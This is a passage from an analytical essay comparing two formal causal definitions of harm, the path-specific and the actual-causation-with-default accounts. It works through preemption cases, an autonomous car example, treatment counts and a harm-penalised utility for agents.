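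The method comes from work on causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) discusses a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which can cause clots too. If the pill caused exactly as many clots as it prevented, it would have no total effect on clots, but its direct effect would still matter to anyone deciding whether to take it. Like Alice, the pill does some damage and prevents another cause of the same damage.

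To calculate path-specific harm, we draw an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. In this case, arrows run from A to G, from A to E, and from E to G. We then take these steps:

1. Choose which arrows to block. Here we block the arrow from A to E.
2. Set A to its default value, 0.
3. Recalculate each variable, but wherever an arrow is blocked, use the actual value of the variable it starts from. The equation for G therefore uses A = 0, while the equation for E uses A = 1.
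4. Compare the resulting utility with the actual one.

Step 3 gives E = 1 − 1 = 0, which is what Eve actually did. G is then 1 − (0 or 0) = 1. Bob keeps his clubs and his utility is 1 instead of 0, so the harm is 1.

| | A | E | G | Bob's utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things were | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Default action, all paths open | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default action, path from A to E blocked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

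Pearl describes a situation that makes sense of giving A two values in one calculation, which may otherwise seem like cheating. A firm bluffs a competitor into falsely believing that it has taken a certain decision. The competitor reacts to the supposed decision, while everything else depends on the real one. In Alice's case, we can imagine that she leaves Bob alone but Eve believes he has already been robbed. Bob would then still have his clubs, which is a good reason to say that Alice is the one who deprived him of them.

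Alice's harm depends on the value at which we hold Eve. If we could choose any value, we could set E = 1, and Alice's harm would be 0 again. Pearl distinguishes fixing a variable at a chosen level from fixing it at the level it would naturally have had under some reference condition. Richens and colleagues use the actual course of events as the reference, so the blocked parts of the model keep the values they actually had.

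This precision requires detailed knowledge of the case. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) look for the conditions under which experiments can reveal path-specific effects. Pearl had already found one that could not be determined from data, even in a model with independent noise terms. Anyone calculating path-specific harm may therefore need the model's equations, including one for what Eve would have done.

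### When the backup is already on its way

Richens and colleagues describe one model in which Eve decides to rob Bob only if Alice does not, and another in which both women have already decided to rob him and Alice gets there first. The second model has separate variables for each woman's decision and its result. It also has an arrow from Alice's robbery to Eve's, because Alice leaves nothing for Eve to take. Blocking that arrow gives a harm of 1, as in the first model.

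Batman's heart attack has this structure, since the cannonball hits him whether or not he is already dead. Adding the variable V, for whether the cannonball kills him, made no difference to CCA, but it changes the path-specific harm. In the simpler model, D = H or C, no arrow runs from the heart attack to the cannonball, so there is nothing to block and the harm is 0. In the model with V, we can block the arrow from H to V. Setting H to 0 then keeps V at 0, so Batman lives, and the heart attack harms him by 60 if we ignore the pain.

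This is harder to picture than the deceived Eve, because a flaming cannonball now hits a living man without killing him, but the calculation assigns the harm as most people would. Beckers and colleagues, who define harm differently, agree that choosing suitable paths gives the right verdict in cases like this one, but object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose them.

The same steps work in other cases that Richens and colleagues don't discuss. The table uses the earlier well-being figures, with not doing the act as the default.

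| Act | Link to the backup | Harm, all paths open | Harm, link blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first assassin fires while a reserve waits | B = 1 − A | 0 | 60 |
| Batman's heart attack | V = C × (1 − H) | 0 | 60 |
| Knight chokes Phil | M = R × (1 − K) | 0 | 10 |
| Late Shooter: X's shot | V = Y × (1 − X) | 0 | 60 |
| Late Shooter: Y's shot | None | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows would help the court in Late Shooter because they distinguish X's shot from Y's, which every account of plural harm treated alike. X's shot is a harm of 60 when the link is blocked, while Y's shot is not a harm on any choice of paths. The method also counts the choking as a harm regardless of what Knight intended or could have done instead. But blocking the path from the firefighter's rescue to the death it prevented would make her a harmer too, so the choice of path is open to dispute.

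### Two assassins who act independently

Richens and colleagues don't work out Two Shooters, but their definition applies to it directly. As before, D = A or B, W = 100 − 60D and both men fire. The act being assessed is the first assassin's, and the default is not firing. The only path from A to the victim's well-being runs through D, and no arrow connects A to B, because the second assassin would have fired whatever the first did. The second shot is therefore part of the context under the definition, and B keeps its actual value of 1 in every calculation.

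| | A, as used in the equation for D | B | D | W | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things were | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | |
| First man does not fire, all paths open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| First man does not fire, path from A to D blocked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 0 |

The harm is 0 for every possible choice of path, and the same is true of the second assassin's shot. Blocking a path helped in Alice's case because it kept Eve at her actual value, which was not robbing Bob. The second assassin actually fired, so keeping him at his actual value means the victim still dies.

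A determined modeller could get a different answer by adding variables. Suppose that V₁ is 1 if the first bullet kills the victim by itself, V₂ is 1 if the second bullet does, and J is 1 if they kill him jointly:

- V₁ = A × (1 − B)
- V₂ = B × (1 − A)
- J = A × B
- D = V₁ or V₂ or J

Both men fire, so V₁ and V₂ are 0, J is 1 and the victim dies, as before. But an arrow now runs from A to V₂. If we block that arrow and set A to 0, then V₁, V₂ and J are all 0 and the victim lives. The first shot now harms him by 60, and by the same reasoning, so does the second.

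That arrow is flawed, however, because the first shot has no influence on the second bullet, which enters the victim's body in the same way whether or not the first man fires. V₂ depends on A only because its definition includes the words "by itself". The heart attack, by contrast, changes what the cannonball does, because the ball hits a dead body instead of killing a living person. Rejecting the model with V₁ and V₂ therefore seems right, although the definition of path-specific harm does not exclude it.

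We could also treat the two shots as a single action whose default is that neither man fires. The harm is then 60, which is Feit's result for the pair, but this leaves open how much harm each man did. Richens and colleagues focus on one agent performing one action, though they say their definitions can be extended to several agents.

For the saboteurs at the factory press, the harm assigned to each depends on timing. If Ana cuts the wires to both interlocks and Ben switches off the same interlocks from the control room a second later, Ben's switch does nothing because the interlocks are already dead. A model that includes this fact has an arrow from Ana's act to the effect of Ben's, and blocking that arrow gives a harm of 40 for Ana and 0 for Ben. If they act at the same moment, there is no such arrow, and neither counts as harming the worker.

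## Actual causation and a default level of well-being

On the path-specific definition, the heart attack harms Batman only if the modeller chooses the right arrow to block. Beckers and colleagues remove this choice by defining harm in terms of actual causation, the relation between a particular event and an outcome it caused. On their test, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under at least one suitable way of holding other things as they actually were. Their definition is a formal version of the causal account of harm, similar to Northcott's contrastive account and closer still to Bontly's. They add a default level of well-being, so that Batman doesn't count as harming Robin by keeping his golf clubs.

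### Holding some things as they were

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the first version of the test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and Beckers and colleagues use this version. His main example is a standard case of preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise.

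Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. The two earlier versions dealt with this by supposing that Billy doesn't throw, in which case the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws. But Billy's throw passes the same test if we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, so those versions needed a further condition to stop his throw from counting as a cause. Halpern changed the definition so that we can hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. We then can't suppose that Billy didn't throw, but we can hold fixed the fact that his rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived.

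The modified test has three clauses. An event, or a group of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if and only if:

- **AC1.** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There is some set of other variables such that, if the event had been different and those variables had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of the event or group meets AC1 and AC2.

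The set in AC2 can be empty, which reduces the clause to the but-for test, so a single event that passes that test always counts as a cause. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of causes. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. When a group of events is a cause, he calls each member "part of a cause".

Beckers and colleagues restate the test as a contrast, in which one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. For example, Suzy's throwing rather than not throwing causes the bottle to shatter rather than survive.

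### A default and a contrast

Let U(o) be the person's well-being in the actual outcome o, and let d be the default utility, the level against which we judge her well-being. An event x harms her if and only if there is an alternative x′ such that:

- **H1.** U(o) < d.
- **H2.** x rather than x′ causes o rather than some other outcome o′, and U(o) < U(o′).

The event *strictly* harms her if the same alternative also satisfies a third clause:

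- **H3.** U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is what would have happened if x′ had replaced x and we had held nothing fixed.

H1 explains why Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin is at 60 without them and would have been at 70 with them, so Batman's keeping them satisfies H2. But nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at 60, and Robin is not below it. They would set it at 70 if Robin had been Batman's caddie for years and had received new clubs at the start of every season, and Batman would then harm him by keeping them. Similarly, they hold that a waiter who gets no tip is below the default in the United States but not in much of Europe.

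They give no general rule for choosing the default, and they consider the resulting disagreements an advantage of their definition. Two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may have different defaults in mind. The default in this definition is a level of well-being, so it applies as easily to a heart attack as to a decision, unlike the default action that Richens and colleagues use.

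H2 requires both that an event cause someone to fall below the default and that there be a better contrast. A case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg shows why the second condition is needed. Barney has a painful disease. Taking pills A and B would cure him completely, taking only A cures him partly, and without A nothing helps. He is misinformed about this and takes only A. Taking A caused his partial cure, which leaves him below full health, but it did not harm him, because he would have been worse off without it, whatever else we hold fixed. H2 also implies that his not taking B harms him, which seems right, because with B he would have recovered completely.

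Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, also define the amount of harm. For a given contrast it is

min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)

or 0 if this is negative, and the harm an event does is the largest such figure over all the contrasts that satisfy the test. So a person can't lose more than the gap between her situation and the default, or more than the event actually cost her. In their example, a restaurant bill comes to $100, the customary tip is $20, and the customer has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $5 she does the waiter no harm. If she leaves $1, she harms him by the $4 she could have added, although he is $19 short of the customary tip.

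### The heart attack, with and without the cannonball's effect

We can apply the definition to Batman's heart attack using the earlier model with V, the variable for whether the cannonball kills him. In that model, V = C × (1 − H), D = H or V, and W = 100 − 60D. The default is 100, his well-being if he lives on.

| | H | C | V | D | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things were | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
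| H set to 0, nothing held fixed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| H set to 0, V held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |

The heart attack and the death both happened, so AC1 holds. The third row satisfies AC2, because the cannonball did not in fact kill Batman, and if we hold that fixed, he survives without the heart attack. AC3 holds because the heart attack is a single event. So the heart attack causes his death rather than his survival. His actual well-being of 40 is below both the default and the 100 in the third row, which satisfies H1 and H2. The second row satisfies H3, since 40 ≤ 40. The heart attack therefore strictly harms Batman, by 60. The cannonball doesn't harm him, because he is dead in the last row, and holding V at 0 makes no difference.

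If we remove V and use the simpler equation D = H or C, setting H to 0 doesn't save Batman, because the cannonball still hits him. The only other variable we could hold fixed is C, and its actual value is 1, so he still dies. The heart attack therefore no longer causes his death or harms him. Only the heart attack and the cannonball together pass the test.

Beckers and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on how we model the case. They say a causal model makes the disagreement explicit, though it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Here the disagreement is easy to settle, because the shorter model leaves out the relevant fact that the cannonball hit a dead man. They give a military case with the same structure. A drone bombs a supposed rebel camp, but the people inside are refugees whom the rebels were about to attack and kill. The rebels never carried out their attack, so we can hold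 that fixed, and the bombing harms the refugees.

H3 is more fragile. Suppose again that the heart attack's pain costs Batman p and the cannonball's would have cost him q. The heart attack still harms him whatever p and q are, because he still survives painlessly when V is held at 0. But H3 now requires 40 − p ≤ 40 − q. So if the cannonball would have hurt even slightly more than the heart attack, the heart attack harms Batman without strictly harming him.

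### A car that hits a fence

Beckers and colleagues introduced strict harm for preventing-worse cases. In their main example, an autonomous car carrying Bob detects a stationary car ahead on a highway, 8 seconds before the two would collide. Its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

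Let F be 1 if the car steers into the fence and T be 1 if it hits the stationary car, so that T = 1 − F. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. The default utility is 1.

| | F | T | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things were | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F set to 0, nothing held fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F set to 0, T held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, steering into the fence causes Bob to be injured rather than unhurt, so it harms him by 0.5. In the middle row, it doesn't strictly harm him, because 0.5 is more than 0. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that there is harm in an almost identical case and use that case against causal accounts. Beckers and colleagues answer that there is harm, but that the manufacturer can argue it was justified.

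Bob disagrees, saying that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and back into his lane. If he is right, F needs a third value for alerting the driver, which leads to a utility of 1. Steering into the fence rather than alerting Bob then satisfies all three clauses, so the car strictly harms him. The definition doesn't determine who is right, but it shows that they disagree about whether alerting Bob was a real option.

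This could give the manufacturer an incentive to build cars with fewer options, since a car that can't alert its driver can't strictly harm him by failing to do so. But the definition also applies to the manufacturer's own choices. If a different design would have left Bob unhurt, the manufacturer strictly harmed him by choosing this design rather than that one.

Beckers and colleagues show that, setting the default aside, strict harm agrees with the counterfactual comparative account (CCA) on any given contrast unless the actual outcome is exactly as good as o″, the outcome that would have occurred under the alternative action. Strict harm improves on CCA when the backup cause would have been exactly as bad, as with the heart attack. When the backup would have been worse, strict harm gives the same verdict as CCA. Jim, who breaks an arm that Joe would have torn off, and the firefighter,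 who breaks the wrist of a man who would have burned, both harm their victims but do not strictly harm them. We may want to say that Jim harmed his victim overall and the firefighter did not, but neither harm nor strict harm distinguishes the two cases.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues leave out H3, saying it rarely matters. That may be true in practice, but H3 matters in many of the cases philosophers have used against CCA.

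### Leaving Batman alone

The same problem about options arises when one person controls both the act and the backup. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done this, he would have sprayed both, but he could also have left Batman alone. Suppose that the default is 100 and that each stinging eye lowers Batman's W by 10, so his W is 90.

H2 requires only that some alternative leads to a better outcome, regardless of what the Joker would otherwise have done. So if leaving Batman alone is among his options, he strictly harms Batman by 10. If the model's only options are spraying one eye and spraying both, no alternative leads to a better outcome, and he does no harm. A third model represents spraying both eyes as a separate act, which he performs if he doesn't spray just one. We can then hold that act fixed at its actual value (he doesn't spray both eyes), as we did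 with the collision.

| Model of the Joker's options | Best contrast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One variable: one eye or both | Both eyes, W = 80 | No harm |
| Two variables: one eye or not, and both eyes if not | No gas, holding the second act at 0, W = 100 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| One variable: no eyes, one eye or both | No gas, W = 100 | Strict harm |

The first two models differ only in how they represent what the Joker would have done otherwise. Beckers and colleagues use a two-variable model for the car and a one-variable model for Veronica, who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. They conclude that Veronica does no harm if her only alternative is to let the woman drown. If we added a variable for whether the woman drowns and held it at its actual value, as they do for the car's collision, the rescue would count as a harm whenever the default is being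 alive and uninjured. They defend a lower default in the drowning woman's case, but they still need a reason to model the two cases differently.

H2 covers everything the agent could have done, which makes it similar to the rule that an act is a harm if any alternative would have been better for the person affected. That rule implied that a woman with £1,000 harms almost every stranger she could have given it to. The default level of well-being avoids this result. The strangers are no worse off than we would expect them to be, so H1 is false in their case.

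Using a default level of well-being also avoids a problem with comparing the assassins' victim to a world where everyone behaves as we expect. That comparison made a pickpocket across the street as harmful as each assassin. The default can be as high as the victim's well-being in that world, but the pickpocket is not a cause of the death. If we remove the theft and hold anything else we like at its actual value, the victim still dies.

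### Where the test finds too much harm

Holding facts fixed can also make harmless acts count as harms. Beckers and colleagues discuss an officer with two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who always does the opposite of what he is told. If the officer orders them to shoot a man, the loyal soldier shoots him. If the officer gives no order, the spy shoots him. Suppose the officer gives no order. To test whether his silence caused the death, we hold fixed that the loyal soldier didn't fire and suppose that the officer gave the order. The spy would then disobey and hold his fire, so nobody would shoot. The officer's silence therefore counts as a cause of the man's death. Beckers and colleagues concede that this is much less plausible than saying that the officer's order causes the death when he gives one. They set the problem aside because it affects theories of causation in general, and mention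 that some theorists add a condition about what is normal.

In a second example from Beckers and colleagues, a woman must choose which of her two children lives, and she would be equally badly off either way. She chooses the first. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch her choice, both children live, so the definition implies that her choice strictly harms her. By symmetry, choosing the second would also have strictly harmed her. This conflicts with their claim elsewhere that it would be counterintuitive to count someone as harmed by the best possible outcome. They could avoid the result by treating the children's fates as parts of a single outcome variable, which would also fit their rule against holding fixed individual parts of an outcome.

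The case of Many Friends, which caused trouble for causal accounts, is a problem here too. The first of a hundred fans gives Batman a pill that raises him from 20 to 70. The last fan's pill, unlike the others, would have raised him to 80. If each fan has a variable for whether she gives him her pill, we can hold fixed that fans 2 to 99 gave him nothing. With that fixed, if the first fan had withheld her pill, the hundredth would have given him hers, and Batman would be at 80. So the first fan causes him to be at 70 rather than 80, and if the default is good health, she harms him by 10. She even strictly harms him, because if she had withheld her pill with nothing held fixed, the second fan's pill would also have left him at 70.

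This doesn't require backtracking, so we can't use the reply that worked for the causal-counterfactual view. We could instead set the default at 70 or below, but Beckers and colleagues say that the default for everyone, including patients, is to be alive and healthy. It would be better to restrict what we may hold fixed, since it is strange to suppose that ninety-eight willing fans each did nothing for no reason. That would require the kind of principled choice that Beckers and colleagues ask Richens and colleagues to make.

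### Applying the test to joint harm

In all of Beckers and colleagues' examples, the cause is a single event, so AC3 is trivially satisfied. But the definition also covers groups of events, so we can apply it to the cases that Feit's theory of plural harm is meant to explain. In each case below, the victim's W is 100 if he lives and 40 if he dies, and the default is 100.

In Two Shooters, D = A or B, and both men fire. If we set A to 0, the second shot still kills the victim, whether or not we hold B at its actual value of 1. So the first shot is not a cause of his death, and neither is the second. If we set both A and B to 0, he lives, and setting only one of them to 0 would not save him. The two shots together are therefore a cause of his death, and they harm him by 60, though neither shot harms him alone.

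Halpern gives the same analysis of a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start it. He says that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes on his definition. On the two earlier versions of the test, the lightning and the match are each a cause. If Beckers and colleagues had used one of those versions, each assassin would harm the victim by himself. They say that most of their paper would apply unchanged to other definitions of actual causation, but Two Shooters is an exception.

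But another of Halpern's examples shows a drawback of the earlier versions. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, not knowing this, puts an antidote in it, and the man survives. He survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and both are true, so the equation has the same form as in Two Shooters. The earlier versions therefore count the antidote as a cause of his survival, though there was no poison for it to counteract. A test that uses only the equations can't count each shot as a cause of death without also counting the antidote as a cause of survival. On the modified test, neither shot is a cause by itself, and neither is the antidote.

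Adding variables for whether the bullets kill the victim singly or jointly changed the path-specific verdict on Two Shooters. It changes this verdict too, making each shot a cause. Halpern considers the same change to the forest fire example and calls it a feature, because including the variables suggests that we care how the fire happened. That is reasonable for an investigator, but the victim's well-being is 40 however many bullets killed him, so we have no similar reason to care when the question is harm.

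We could also add only the variable for whether the second bullet kills the victim by itself, V₂ = B × (1 − A), so that D = A or V₂. On this model the first assassin harms the victim and the second does not, although they fired at the same moment. The equations are the same as those for the heart attack and the cannonball. We can choose between the models only by looking at the facts, and the second bullet, unlike the cannonball, hit the victim while he was alive.

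The other cases are quicker to work out:

- **Three Shooters.** Two bullets are enough to kill, and three men fire. Removing one shot leaves two, so no single shot is a cause. Removing any two saves the victim, so each of the three pairs is a cause and harms him by 60. The three shots together are not minimal, so they are not a further cause.
- **Deadly Mixture.** Here D = X × Y, and removing either injection saves the victim. Each injection is a cause and harms him by 60. The pair fails AC3.
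- **Late Shooter.** X shoots Z dead, and Y fires into the body. With a variable for whether Y's shot kills him, V = Y × (1 − X), we can hold V at 0 and remove X's shot, and Z lives. X's shot harms Z by 60. Removing Y's shot changes nothing, so it does no harm, and the pair fails AC3 because X's shot is enough.

The minimal plurality account gives these same verdicts in Two Shooters, Three Shooters and Deadly Mixture. The verdicts match because, when the events don't affect each other and nothing in the model lies between them and the death, holding some of them at their actual values changes nothing. AC2 then means that the person would have fared differently without the group, and AC3 serves as the account's second condition. So if the default is high enough, this definition reduces to the minimal plurality account when we hold nothing fixed.

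The definition therefore inherits the main objection to that account, since it implies that the two injections in Deadly Mixture harm the victim separately but not together. Jedenheim-Edling's suggested defence, that we confuse the group with its members, is a little stronger when applied to causes. If each injection caused the death, nobody would list the pair as a third cause. Still, it is natural to say that the two injections together killed him.

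The Torturers case shows that AC3 is ambiguous. X's act causes the victim to suffer 100 units of pain rather than 75, and the two acts together cause 100 rather than 0. If a smaller group of acts rules out a larger one only when its absence would have led to the same better outcome, both X's act and the pair are harms, as on Feit's quantified account. If it is enough that its absence would have led to any different outcome, only X's act is a harm, as on the minimal account. Beckers and colleagues say that their contrastive test picks out the same causes as Halpern's original one. That requires the second reading, because X's act is by itself a but-for cause of the pain being 100.

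The definition improves on the minimal plurality account when one event affects what another does. In the table, an asterisk marks an event that harms the victim but does not strictly harm him.

| Case | Minimal plurality account | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two Shooters | The two shots together | The two shots together |
| Three Shooters | Each pair of shots | Each pair of shots |
| Deadly Mixture | Each injection | Each injection |
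| Late Shooter | The two shots together | X's shot |
| Heart attack and cannonball | The two events together | The heart attack |
| Poisoner and Shooter | The poisoning | The poisoning, and the shot* |
| Bobby Knight | The rage | The rage, and the choking* |

In Poisoner and Shooter, Y shoots Norcross only because the poison has sent Norcross to the soda machine, so Feit had trouble including the shot in any group that harms him. If we now hold fixed the fact that the poison did not kill Norcross and remove the shot, he lives, so the shot harms him. It does not strictly harm him, because without it he would have died painfully from the poison.

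Knight's choking of Phil harms him in the same way. The dismemberment never happened, so Feit had to look for an actual event to put in its place. The test doesn't require one, because it lets us hold the dismemberment at its actual value of 0. If we also include leaving Phil alone among Knight's options, the choking strictly harms him.

This definition, like the path-specific one, gives a court a reason to make X rather than Y pay compensation in Late Shooter. In Two Shooters, the court would learn only that the two men together harmed the victim by 60, and would still need another rule for dividing the compensation between them.

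## The dispute over paths and defaults, and the effect on a harm-averse agent

The two formal definitions can lead to the same verdicts on Batman's heart attack, Late Shooter and Two Shooters, but a modeller using the definition by Richens and colleagues must choose a default action and causal paths, while one using the definition by Beckers and colleagues must choose a default level of well-being. Each team has published objections to the other's approach. The disagreement matters in practice because an agent built to avoid harm will avoid only what meets its definition of harm.

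### The theft and the merciful shot

Richens and colleagues defend the choice of paths with two stories. In one, two thieves, Alice and Eve, are stalking Bob, who has $2. Eve, the better thief, plans to take both dollars, but she can't if someone else robs Bob first, because he would call the police. Alice sees Eve and takes $1 before Eve can act. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her and can see Bob but not Eve. She shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

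Most people would say that Alice harms Bob by taking his dollar. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue that she doesn't harm him by shooting him. Yet the same equations describe both stories. Let E be 1 if Eve is there, A be 1 if Alice acts, and M be 1 if Eve carries out her worse plan:

- A = E
- M = E × (1 − A)
- U = A + 2 × (1 − A) × (1 − M)

Bob's utility U is 2 if nobody touches him, 1 if Alice acts, and 0 if Eve does.

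| | A | M | U | Harm of Alice's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things were | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Alice does nothing, all paths open | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice does nothing, path from A to M blocked | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A rule that always blocks the path to the backup counts the shot as a harm, and a rule that never blocks it counts the theft as harmless. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single formula fits both cases, so they block the path for the theft and leave it open for the shot. In their view, "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no unambiguous answer, because an act can be harmful in its direct effect and harmless overall.

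Their reason for leaving the path open is that Alice fired because of what Eve would otherwise have done. But this makes the verdict depend on Alice's motives, which the equations leave out. Suppose the shooter is a hired killer who neither knows nor cares that Eve has captured Bob, or that the thief is a friend who takes $1 to save him the other one. The numbers stay the same, but the same reasoning now implies that the shooting is harmful and the theft is not. Some people will accept that, but it is an awkward basis for designing an AI system, because the system's own purposes would determine which consequences of its acts count as harm.

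### Which choices the modeller has to make

Beckers and colleagues object that the choice of paths gives the modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom" to tailor the results. In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. The model of this case has three arrows, so there are eight ways to block some, all or none of them. Three of the eight give a harm of 1 and the other five give 0.

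Richens and colleagues reply that every question about harm needs inputs of this kind. Researchers who study treatment effects, for example, routinely choose which causal paths to include. Richens and colleagues add that the default utility is another input the modeller chooses.

The two stories support this reply. Suppose Bob's default utility is 2, meaning he keeps his money or his life. His actual utility of 1 is below the default. If we hold fixed that Eve did not carry out her plan and remove Alice's act, his utility is 2, so Alice harms him by 1. If we remove her act and hold nothing fixed, his utility is 0, so she does not strictly harm him. The definition gives both verdicts in both stories because the equations and utilities are the same. Someone who thinks the theft is a harm and the shot is not must change the default.

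Beckers and colleagues let the default depend on context, so we could lower Bob's to 1 on the grounds that a captive can expect nothing better than a painless death. Alice's shot then does no harm. But if Alice had not fired, Eve's torture would have harmed Bob by only 1 instead of 2, and if Eve had killed him painlessly, she would have done no harm. Eve's own threat would have lowered the default and so reduced the harm attributed to her.

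Richens and colleagues give a similar example without violence. Eve plans to rob Bob but would be deterred if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing about this, decides not to give Bob her club, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as a harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Alice's decision also caused him to fall below that default, so she harms him as well. If harm is instead measured against a default action of not giving him the club, Alice does no harm.

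In their next example, Bob has $1. Alice steals $K by hacking his credit card, and his colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. If the default is $1, Bob doesn't end up below it, so the theft doesn't count as harming him. To get a harm of K, we would have to set the default at 1 + K or more, which would mean that the more Alice stole, the more money Bob was entitled to. The path-specific formula gives K if we block the path from the theft to Eve's gift. Beckers and colleagues could instead measure Bob's utility before Eve steps in, but then someone has to choose when to measure it.

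### The drowning soldier

The main counterexample in Richens and colleagues' reply concerns a soldier drowning in a river. His officer is on the bank and has a duty to help him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. P will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and Q will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and Q shoots the soldier dead. Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, and L be 1 if the soldier lives:

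- P = R
- Q = 1 − R
- L = R × (1 − P) × (1 − Q)

The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But P did not fire, and we can hold that fixed under the test for actual causation. If we then suppose that the officer attempts a rescue, Q doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives. The officer's inaction therefore caused the death, and if the default is survival, it harmed the soldier. It *strictly* harmed him, since with nothing held fixed, a rescue attempt would have left him just as badly off.

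| | R | P | Q | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things were | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rescue, nothing held fixed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue, P held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the plain formula, the officer does no harm, because P would have shot the soldier during the rescue. If the path from R to P is blocked, the officer does count as doing harm, but Richens and colleagues say that harm with the path blocked is intuitively not what we are asking about.

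Their model has no variable for drowning. When R is 0, L is 0 whatever Q does, because the soldier drowns. So on the test for actual causation, Q's shot isn't a cause of his death either, although Richens and colleagues take it as obvious that Q harmed him. This is easy to fix by adding the missing variable. The soldier drowns only if there is no rescue and nobody shoots him first. He did not in fact drown, and if we hold that fixed and remove Q's shot, he lives, so Q harms him. The correction doesn't change the verdict on the officer, so the objection still stands.

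The officer's case resembles the theft of the golf clubs. Eve's restraint depended on Alice's robbery, just as P's restraint depended on the officer's staying on the bank. If we hold that restraint fixed and undo what the agent did, we get the popular verdict on Alice but the wrong one on the officer. The obvious difference is that Alice took the clubs herself, while the officer failed to prevent a death that someone else caused. Neither formula contains that distinction, so the rule "always block the path to the backup" would not be the principled method that Beckers and colleagues ask for.

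Beckers and colleagues set aside their own case of the officer and the spy as a problem for theories of causation in general, but the problem carries over to their definition of harm.

### How many patients a treatment harms

The teams also disagree about the two treatments that both save 80% of patients. In a 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues count 16 of every 100 patients as harmed by treatment 1, while Richens and colleagues count none.

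Both counts follow from the same model, but Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment, while Beckers and colleagues compare it with everything the doctor could have done and take a cure as the default. On the second approach, 16 (80%) of the 20 deaths after treatment 1 count as harms, because those patients would have survived treatment 2. All 20 deaths after treatment 2 count as harms, because the drug killed those patients before the disease could. By the same method, doing nothing harms 46 of the 50 patients who die untreated, since the other 4 (8%) would have died on either drug.

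| Per 100 patients | Survive | Harmed, Richens and colleagues | Harmed, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 10 | 20 |

Richens and colleagues say that doctors normally describe a medicine's harms by comparing it with a placebo, not with the best drug for each patient. Their count fits that practice, while the other count fits a family's complaint that the hospital chose the wrong drug. The two formulas seem to apply to different questions.

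The formulas also differ in how hard they are to compute. To apply the test for actual causation, a program may have to search through every alternative action and every set of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether harm occurred is DP-complete, which means the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, but they expect real models to have few variables with few values. Richens and colleagues answer that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, so such a search is impossible.

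### A utility function with a penalty for harm

Richens and colleagues want an agent to weigh harm when it acts, so they subtract a penalty from the person's utility:

V = U − λh

Here h is the harm, and λ (lambda) sets how averse to harm the agent is. They call V the "harm-penalised utility". If λ is 0, the agent maximises the person's expected utility. If λ is positive, it gives up some expected utility to avoid harm. Since expected benefit minus expected harm is the gain in expected utility, maximising V means maximising expected benefit minus (1 + λ) times expected harm. An agent with λ = 1 needs two units of benefit to make up for each unit of harm.

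V is 0.8 for treatment 1 whatever the value of λ, and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so any aversion to harm favours treatment 1. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, leaving patients untreated harms no one, so an agent would prefer it to giving them treatment 2. This is true of an agent that only minimises harm. But V for no treatment is 0.5, so an agent that maximises V prefers no treatment to treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

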